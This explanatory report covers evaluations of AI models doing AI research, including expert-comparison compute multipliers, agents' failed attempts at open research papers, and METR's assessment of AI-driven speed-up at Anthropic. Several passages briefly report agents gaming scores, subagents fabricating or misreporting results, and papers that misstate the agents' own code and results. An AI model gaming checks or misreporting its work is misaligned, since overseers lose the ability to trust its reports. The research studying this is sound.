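The experiments must run one at a time and can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Only hours when the chip is busy count toward this limit, so the Researcher can think for as long as it likes within an overall limit of 120 hours. It sees its scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a separate set whose scores it never sees. This prevents it from adjusting its methods to the test data, as agents could in Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude.

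Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field first. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The baseline for each task is the best expert's run, which is a high standard because a model has to match the best of about three specialists rather than a typical one.

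The models might have done better if they could see the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It did about as well as it had with a separate Coder, so splitting the jobs seems to have had little effect on its performance.

### What the compute multiplier measures

The main result for each model is its compute multiplier, which compares how many chip-hours the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

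compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the model used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Each model attempted each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of each model's multipliers, first within each task and then across tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

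This comparison doesn't work well for models far from the experts' level. A very weak model never matches the expert's first attempt, so every such model would receive the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the results into expert units using models that can be compared with both references.

A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip. This differs slightly from needing half as many chips, because a longer run gives the Researcher more rounds of learning from its results.

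### Models overtook the experts in 2026

The table gives the compute multiplier and the final quality for some of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Final quality ignores how long the work took. It is 0 for a deliberately crude solution and 1 for the best expert's final score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final quality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
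| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
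| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The next three are probably ahead of the experts too, but they could be level or slightly behind. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that (6.6 to 54). Over a year, the multiplier would grow about 16-fold at the new rate and 1.8-fold at the old one. The change came with the release of GPT-5.2. When they repeated the analysis in other ways, such as by leaving out the two newest models, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

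None of the four leading models' final submissions broke the rules, a big improvement on the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful instructions and to tasks that leave little room for cheating.

### Why speed improved more than final quality

Final quality has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier. It has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023, with no clear acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, while final quality rose by a factor of only 1.6.

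Both figures can be right because progress on a fixed problem usually slows after researchers find the big gains. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that follows the same path twice as fast reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. If each doubling of time continues to add 0.1, the model finishes at 1.1 after 40 hours. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher than the expert's, which is close to what Opus 5.5 achieved.

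The multiplier matters more to a laboratory that knows what it wants and is short of chips, but final quality is the better guide if the laboratory hopes AI will find things its own researchers never would. The models are only slightly ahead of the experts on final quality. The tasks left room for a larger lead, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them so that the best possible score is far above the experts'.

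Some of the acceleration may also come from how the multiplier works. Late in an expert's run, when the score is barely moving, a slightly better result can correspond to many more hours, so models that have recently reached this level would seem to improve very suddenly. Consistent with this, the doubling time gets longer if Jaffe and Sherburn count only the early hours of each run. But the effect is modest, and the doubling time stays between 1.7 and 5.0 months when they count 10 hours or more.

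In METR's 2024 comparison, people overtook AI agents when both had more time. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that more time would have let their experts regain the lead. Newer models also use their time better. Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

### How experts and models handle chance

The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. If someone trains the same model twice from different random starting numbers, the two scores will differ slightly. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure this variation and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. For example, if repeated runs differ by 0.02, one run that scores 0.01 higher is no reason to keep a change. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an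 improvement was real.

The experts also usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about twice as many experiments per run as the leading models. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

The leading models outscored the experts despite this weakness, probably because scoring in these tasks has little random variation. In a real laboratory the mistake could be much more expensive, since a team might put a useless change into a full-size training run after a lucky result.

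Models have also slowly improved at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the results that came before each one, and asked them to predict the score. The simplest prediction is that the score will equal the previous one, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between that simple prediction and the limit. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. A Researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chip time to get it, so this skill should raise the multiplier. But it has improved too gradually to explain much of the jump since December 2025.

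More thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions in advance for stopping an experiment. They estimate that it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

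### None of the solutions contained an invention

Jaffe and Sherburn took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort them into four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow a known recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- Composed submissions combine known parts in a new way and use each part more or less as published.
- Modified submissions make a structural change to at least one known part.
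- Invented submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

Fable classified none of the 540 submissions as invented. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including those that failed. It classified most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 as tuned, and most from better runs as composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 2026 models.

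The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With 40 hours on one chip, a sensible researcher combines methods that already work instead of risking the time on a new one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models *could* invent something. It fits Jack Clark's view that much of AI research needs very little inspiration. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if the known methods run out and further gains depend on new ideas.

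### When the Researcher doesn't know the scoring rule

Researchers at AI companies seldom have a perfect measure of progress and often have to build their own. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this in four of the tasks by telling the models that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and by showing them no scores while they worked.

Without the score, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The best estimate is a rough halving, but it is uncertain because there were only four tasks and neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks without the score, and they would probably have done worse too, so the models may compare better with experts under these conditions than the lower figures suggest.

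In almost every run, both models responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as a test, but scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. This looks like progress in designing evaluations, an ability that METR's staff still found weak in November. However, a test for one's own use is easier to design than one that other researchers would want.

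### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it does not test whether the Researcher could have found a better one. The evidence on whether AI can find good problems is weaker and less favourable to AI.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test uses only the judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. These figures measure agreement with expert opinion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded.

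Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that recent AI models were much better at designing political science studies than at choosing important questions. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. The graders preferred GPT-4's designs 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every 2026 model more than half the time. They mostly did not judge the models' questions to be more important than Snyder's.

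Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so a model that beats them might not beat the study he would design today. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in their field is a clear enough concept for AI to aim at. If experts can't agree on what a good question is, low marks for a model's questions are weak evidence that it lacks an ability the experts have.

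AI research teams get some feedback on their choice of projects, because they eventually find out whether a project improved the model. But they rarely learn how a different project would have turned out, so companies would find it hard to train an AI system on this feedback.

### Small tasks and cheap agents

Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks are much tidier than the work inside a leading AI company. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, nobody has to coordinate with other teams, and everything fits on one chip. A method that works well at this size may fail in a full-size model, as one method from Anthropic's agents did. These differences could make the models look better than they would in real research.

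The comparison is also unfair to the models on cost. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including chip time, while an average expert run cost $9,123, most of it salary. For the price of one expert run, a company could run the model about 30 times and keep the best result, or let it think for much longer.

The experts had to get used to an odd way of working. The monitor rejected between five and six of their descriptions per run, usually for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no chip time and became much rarer as the experts got more practice, so they probably didn't affect the scores much. The experts' lack of AI help matters more. Researchers at AI companies now have that help all the time, and nobody has measured how far an expert with a good model would outperform the model alone.

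### What taste does in the AI Futures Model

Research taste is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over a company's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI systems keep improving themselves. Better coding helps less and less in this process because computing power limits how many experiments can be run, so a fast take-off depends mostly on how much the AI learns from each one.

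The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a case in which better taste is enough to make progress accelerate, without more chips or better coding. Each improvement in AI software makes the next one harder to find, but also produces an AI with better taste, which helps find it.

Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling of it meant that keeping up the same pace took 2^0.315, or 1.24, times as much research effort. The same doubling improved the AI's taste by a factor of only 2^0.248, or 1.19. Taste therefore falls behind, and progress slows. Let *b* be the time one doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took:

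*b* = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If the first doubling took 10 months and *b* were 1.2, the next two would take 12 and 14.4 months. With a *b* of 0.7, they would take 7 and 4.9 months. Progress accelerates when *b* is below 1, as it was in 38% of the simulations.

The numbers for taste were partly guesswork, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that early results from TasteVal led Eli Lifland to raise his estimate of AI taste's rate of improvement by about a tenth, and also influenced Brendan Halstead's estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo left his estimate unchanged because it was already higher than theirs.

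Jaffe and Sherburn then put their final result into the model. They measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and was rising by about 15 points a year in August. Kokotajlo's August settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points, but on TasteVal it has recently doubled every 4.6 points. The faster rate raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. It also moves the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, from mid-2030 to late 2028.

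Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on eight small tasks. It also assumes that choosing problems, which they did not measure, improves at the same rate as designing experiments. Even if these assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points. At the slow end, a taste-only singularity would be slightly less likely than Kokotajlo's own settings imply. The evidence is also not fully independent of the forecast, since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design of TasteVal.

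Jaffe and Sherburn add their result to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Under most of the model's assumptions, progress in algorithms can then sustain itself, provided that AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. A company that still relied on people to choose its problems would have to pay at least some human researchers.

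## What happens when AI systems are given an open research question?

In tests during 2026, AI agents working on open research questions handled the programming and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the papers they wrote fell well short of a leading conference's standard. They often started with sensible ideas, abandoned them after small or badly designed experiments, and then defended whatever was left. The models tested are now several months old, which matters a lot because models are improving so quickly.

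### How a shadow evaluation works

An open research question comes with no set score to improve, so the researcher has to decide what would count as a good answer. That makes the results hard to judge. Reviewers at AI conferences are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A few AI-written papers have passed this kind of review, including one at the main ACL conference on language research in 2025. But AI systems write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that were accepted.

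Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had written a strong but unpublished paper, gave its central question to an agent, and asked those researchers to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

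They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that people could measure, and control by changing the numbers that make up the model.

The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from its examples, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to work without the correct answers for the new data and rely on a distinctive feature of this type of model.

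Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model work on a computer. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for renting chips, and full web access, and could hand work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. They had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six when both agents stopped with papers that their own AI reviewer still rated "weak reject". Apart from that, people only repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite.

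### What the original authors thought

The personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. Both also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected most to a "proof by example" fallacy in the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

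Nguyen thought the only respectable result was an alarm that used nothing specific to TabPFN but beat two existing methods on artificial data. On real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and guessing would score 0.5.

The engineering went much better. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The agents did not get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered this question in an earlier survey by Kirgis and colleagues had expected them to.

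Seven of eleven also expected the agents to pick out favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this, although Anthropic's agents had gamed their score in several ways. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents may have had less to gain from cheating because they had no score to raise, but they also dropped attractive claims that their own experiments contradicted.

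### How the agents lost their best ideas

Both reviewers said their own early ideas resembled the agents' first hypotheses. The agents could evidently think of good directions, but they did not test them properly.

Kirgis and colleagues had seen this problem in practice runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, unless a subagent declared the exploration sufficient sooner. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It ran a quick test of the first, got some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a new approach and instead set out to show that the task was impossible.

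A small experiment can easily miss a method that works. If it would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that abandons a method after one failure would abandon a good method 70% of the time. An agent that tested three good methods once each would abandon all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and might well conclude that nothing works. The agents also tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they abandoned those first.

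Criticism did not lead the agents to recover the ideas. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as those to the hand-picked personality traits and to the sweeping conclusion drawn from six statistics the agents had devised themselves. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Part of the trouble was that the agents gave similar weight to the serious objections and the many minor ones mixed in with them.

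According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its draft was rejected again. A researcher with a rejected draft would normally use the remaining money.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent made the opposite mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. It found a real dataset, an improvement on the mostly artificial data in the first run, but it also ended with a negative result and no new method.

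### Two papers and reviewers who knew

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. But both rejections were clear, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Randomness in conference reviewing is a bigger concern for borderline papers than for these.

Bias is a more serious concern. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They brought in collaborators with other views, and the team published the experts' reviews, so outsiders can judge at least part of the evidence. Bias is also a poor explanation for the whole result, because the reviewers identified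 specific errors that would also be mistakes in a human's paper, such as concluding that something is impossible after six failed attempts.

The evaluation had no human comparison. The original authors had months and far more chip time, and many good PhD students would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they set the budgets with the authors' advice and gave each agent only one question from a longer paper. A better answer is that the first two agents left money unspent, so they did not stop for lack of funds. Still, a person given the same six days might have produced something equally weak, and then the scores would be weaker evidence of what AI in particular lacks.

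The agents also had to hand in a paper, even if all their ideas had failed. A human researcher in that position can tell a supervisor that there is nothing to publish yet. This requirement may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its claim of impossibility.

Newer models might do better. Opus 4.8 was already behind the leaders by late 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Inside OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

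But newer models still fall short on less tidy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks were ordinary work at a research institute rather than research for a NeurIPS paper, so the result is only indirect evidence about open research. A month earlier, David Owen and Lynette Bye had given "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" as Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI R&D.

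### Looking for a method somebody else has found

Another kind of test scores agents on a published research problem without showing them the published solution. For *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan took well-regarded AI papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had improved on. An agent then had up to 24 hours on one chip to beat the older methods, and could in principle match or beat the missing one.

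This setup separates two parts of research that the shadow evaluations combine. The agent is given a definition of success but has to find an approach that nobody has described to it. An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and also scored far below the experts on TasteVal, so this result mainly shows how early agents performed.

An agent can do very well when the search is better defined. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that the company's researchers had chosen after more than 200,000 chip-hours of experiments. It also questioned and tested some of their earlier conclusions. But the researchers had fixed the model, the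 training code and the scoring method, and had told the agent that the answer would be a mixture of data. In *ResearchGym*, the agent first had to work out what kind of change might help.

### Faster chips did not improve the papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested whether more computing power would help agents whose experiments were too small, and found that it did not.

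Zhang and colleagues gave three AI agents 13 broad topics in computer science, such as computer vision and operating systems. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, choosing its own question and running the experiments for each paper, which produced 117 papers in total. All three agents then reviewed every paper and scored it from 0 to 10, with access to its code and results. The researchers also inspected the work themselves and judged that no paper was good enough for a leading conference.

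Three faults were common:

| Fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments too limited to support a conclusion | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Limited experiments typically used one small dataset, one size of model or a single run where several were necessary. These all look like ways to save GPU time, so Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs, three times each, on H100s instead of the slower A6000s. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

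Experimental design, which is part of research taste, limited Codex in this setting. If slow chips had been holding it back, it should have used the faster ones to run larger experiments or more of them, and its scores should have risen. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project, the fewest of the three agents, and often described its work as a pilot study. When a plan calls for one dataset and one model, a faster chip only finishes the same inadequate experiment sooner. The same explanation fits the two shadow-evaluation agents that left most of their money unspent.

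The comparison covers only 24 papers on each type of chip, all from one agent. A drop of a quarter of a point could easily be chance, so it is no reason to think that faster chips do harm. Zhang and colleagues also describe the hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in one place and eight in another. The scores came from AI reviewers, which might have missed a real improvement.

AI reviewers have trouble telling good papers from bad. Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the finished paper, on 200 human submissions to a leading conference. Human reviewers had given the accepted papers an average of 6.54 and the rejected ones 5.02. The AI tool's averages were much closer, at 5.59 and 5.34. The tool was also the most lenient reviewer in the shadow evaluations, where both agents trusted its favourable verdicts on early drafts too much.

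Zhang and colleagues also noticed that AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results, which they say human reviewers would not count as a strength. An agent that revises its paper to satisfy such reviewers could easily end up writing the kind of careful, heavily qualified paper with little to report that the shadow-evaluation agents wrote.

### Reasoning, training or software?

These failures have at least three possible causes. The models may not reason well enough. They may reason well enough but have learned bad habits from training on short tasks that a computer can check. Or the software around them may handle memory, time and instructions badly. The shadow evaluations' co-authors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame a tendency to stick with an early conclusion.

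Software probably explains some of it. An agent cannot keep everything from a project lasting days in memory, so the program running it has to condense its earlier work, and instructions can get lost. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of what it had in memory each time. Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought weak software might explain a failed run.

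But both runs failed in much the same way despite the difference in restarts, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A similar OpenClaw agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app, so OpenClaw can support at least some long projects. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to redesign their software after the practice runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, a mistake much like those the redesign was meant to fix.

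The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol changed both the model and the software, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Running several models in the same software, and one model in several kinds of software, would separate their effects. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has done the first of these. It gave many models the same task, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found large differences in how well they chose and carried out experiments. Those differences must come mostly from the models. However, the task had a clear score, so software might matter more in a project where the agent has to keep track of its own goals.

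Reasoning is harder to assess. In practice runs with extended reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Switching it on helped with both problems, but the agents still gave up on ideas too early. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI study in which Opus 4.8 and two other leading models played a complicated board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they kept notes on what they had learned. That looks like a weakness in learning from experience.

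On the other hand, Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, where it had a set problem and a score. It seems able to reason about experiments fairly well when it is given a goal. Its AI reviewers, at least one of them another copy of the same kind of agent, also spotted the worst flaws in its papers. A model that can recognise a flaw but doesn't act on it may be missing something other than reasoning ability.

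Training would explain much of this. A model that has practised mostly on short tasks with a definite end has little reason to learn when to start over, or how much it can do in five days. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge time because they learn from human writing, even though a model can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Models also stop early on other kinds of tasks. On PostTrainBench, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Wu et al. (2026), in *InnovatorBench*, found similar impatience and poor resource management in older models, along with a habit of reasoning from templates.

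To help separate the causes, someone could stop the TabPFN agent at hour fourteen, tell it only that its evidence was too weak to rule anything out, and let it continue. If it then designed a proper test and made progress, the missing skill would be knowing when to doubt a result, which better training or even an automatic reminder might supply. If it kept running poor experiments, weak reasoning would be a likelier cause. A more expensive test would be to train the same model on long projects graded by experts, without changing its size or software, and then give it new questions from other fields.

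Such training needs a large supply of reliable grades, and experts spent days on each review. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide the grades, since AI reviewers rejected both papers, neither of which deserved acceptance. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether AI reviewers can pick out good papers would require mixing agents' papers with strong unpublished human ones.

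## Where do AI companies still need human thinking?

AI companies still rely on people to set research priorities, supply most of the central ideas and check what agents produce. In the tests of open-ended research, nobody stopped agents from giving up on good ideas too early, but a researcher at a company can step in when that happens. Agents with poor judgement can therefore speed up research a great deal if somebody with better judgement directs them.

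### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on algorithms and computing power, staff surveys, and records of people's code output and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its own list of the data, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews left out some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined a few data requests.

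METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

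The estimate depends partly on three models that the public has not seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure of 1.7 Anthropic published earlier did not include the newest models.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A jump followed by progress at the old pace can look like a faster trend. After allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4, as Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast reports. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at its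 usual average rate and still increase in one large step. METR has a stronger reply, which is that other internal evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence against Ord's point because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's data, reports that leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index. That is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover overlapping periods and different versions of the index, but they are a reason not to assume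 that every company has doubled its pace.

The index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, and METR does not know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. The index may sometimes miss progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### How METR attributes the speed-up to AI

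METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the company's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, then on the simplest reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since progress accelerated around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff in several areas told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. Some also described early signs of Claude doing research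 by itself in several parts of the training process.

The speed-up began in late 2025, just as Claude's coding improved, but this timing is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part at the start, and that AI's share has grown since. The argument by elimination also works only if METR considered all the likely causes, which outsiders can't check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

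Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher had seen very promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this example, a person has the ideas, Claude tries them out, and somebody decides which results are worth pursuing. As with the nine copies of Claude, running many experiments with little effort partly makes up for a lack of research taste, but it doesn't replace the ability to think of ideas worth trying.

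Rodriguez reports that at the beginning of 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view changed several times as it learned more. METR didn't list the time and attention of the people who direct the research. If it is right about the other four, this could be the factor that limits the pace, but METR's public findings don't establish that.

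The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which promises stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less sure of this than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas the August statement compares research with and without AI. Both could be right if AI caused only 80% of the speed-up.

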